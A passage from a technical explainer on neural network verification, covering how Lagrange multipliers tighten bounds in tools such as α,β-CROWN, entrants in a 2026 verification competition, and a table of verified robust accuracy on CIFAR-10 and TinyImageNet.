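$$\max_{-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1} \; (2 - \beta)\,x_1 + (\beta - 1)\,x_2 = |2 - \beta| + |\beta - 1|,$$

which is 1 at $\beta = 1$. This is the true maximum for inputs that satisfy the assumption. The multiplier can't be negative, because the split is an inequality.

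The method that was much faster than Gurobi's dual simplex solves the same kind of problem. The bound is a piecewise linear function of one multiplier, with breakpoints where a coefficient changes sign, here at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The method sorts these breakpoints and checks the slopes between them to find the best multiplier exactly, without a step size. With several constraints, Zhou and colleagues adjust one multiplier at a time. They use the result to tighten neuron ranges throughout the network after a split, which α,β-CROWN had not done before because recomputing the ranges took too long. This cut the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks, and the 2025 competition version of α,β-CROWN already included the method.

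*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* also uses multipliers. It attaches a nonnegative multiplier $\gamma$ to each constraint that ties several neurons together and optimises it alongside the slopes, and every permitted choice gives a valid bound. The Lagrangian of Fukuda and colleagues comes closest to the 2018 formulation because it has multipliers on all the linear-layer equations, but SABRE uses it to choose splits. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions a search over multipliers for every layer equation. The descriptions are short, so this isn't conclusive, but the leading tools no longer seem to use the full dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, though they rely heavily on related methods.

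SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much splitting adds. It attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison understates how much can be proved without splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed properties that CROWN could prove.

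The same report shows how much verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved since the weak classifier of 2018. Konstantin Kaulen trained the networks below with a method designed to make them verifiable, then ran α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and perturbation size | Network | Correct without perturbation | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
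|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The first two rows don't show whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The wide network's share of images verified as robust is almost six percentage points lower, but its share of timeouts is nearly eight points higher, and any of the images that timed out might be robust. Finding out would take faster or tighter verification, not just better training.

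Explicit multipliers may also come back into use as evidence that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues name the long-term goal of requiring competitors to supply a checkable proof whenever they declare that a property holds. The competition currently checks counterexamples by running the network on them, but has no comparable test for a claimed proof. For a ReLU network, a tool that optimises slopes could use the backward pass above to convert them into the $\mu$ and $\lambda$ of a certificate.
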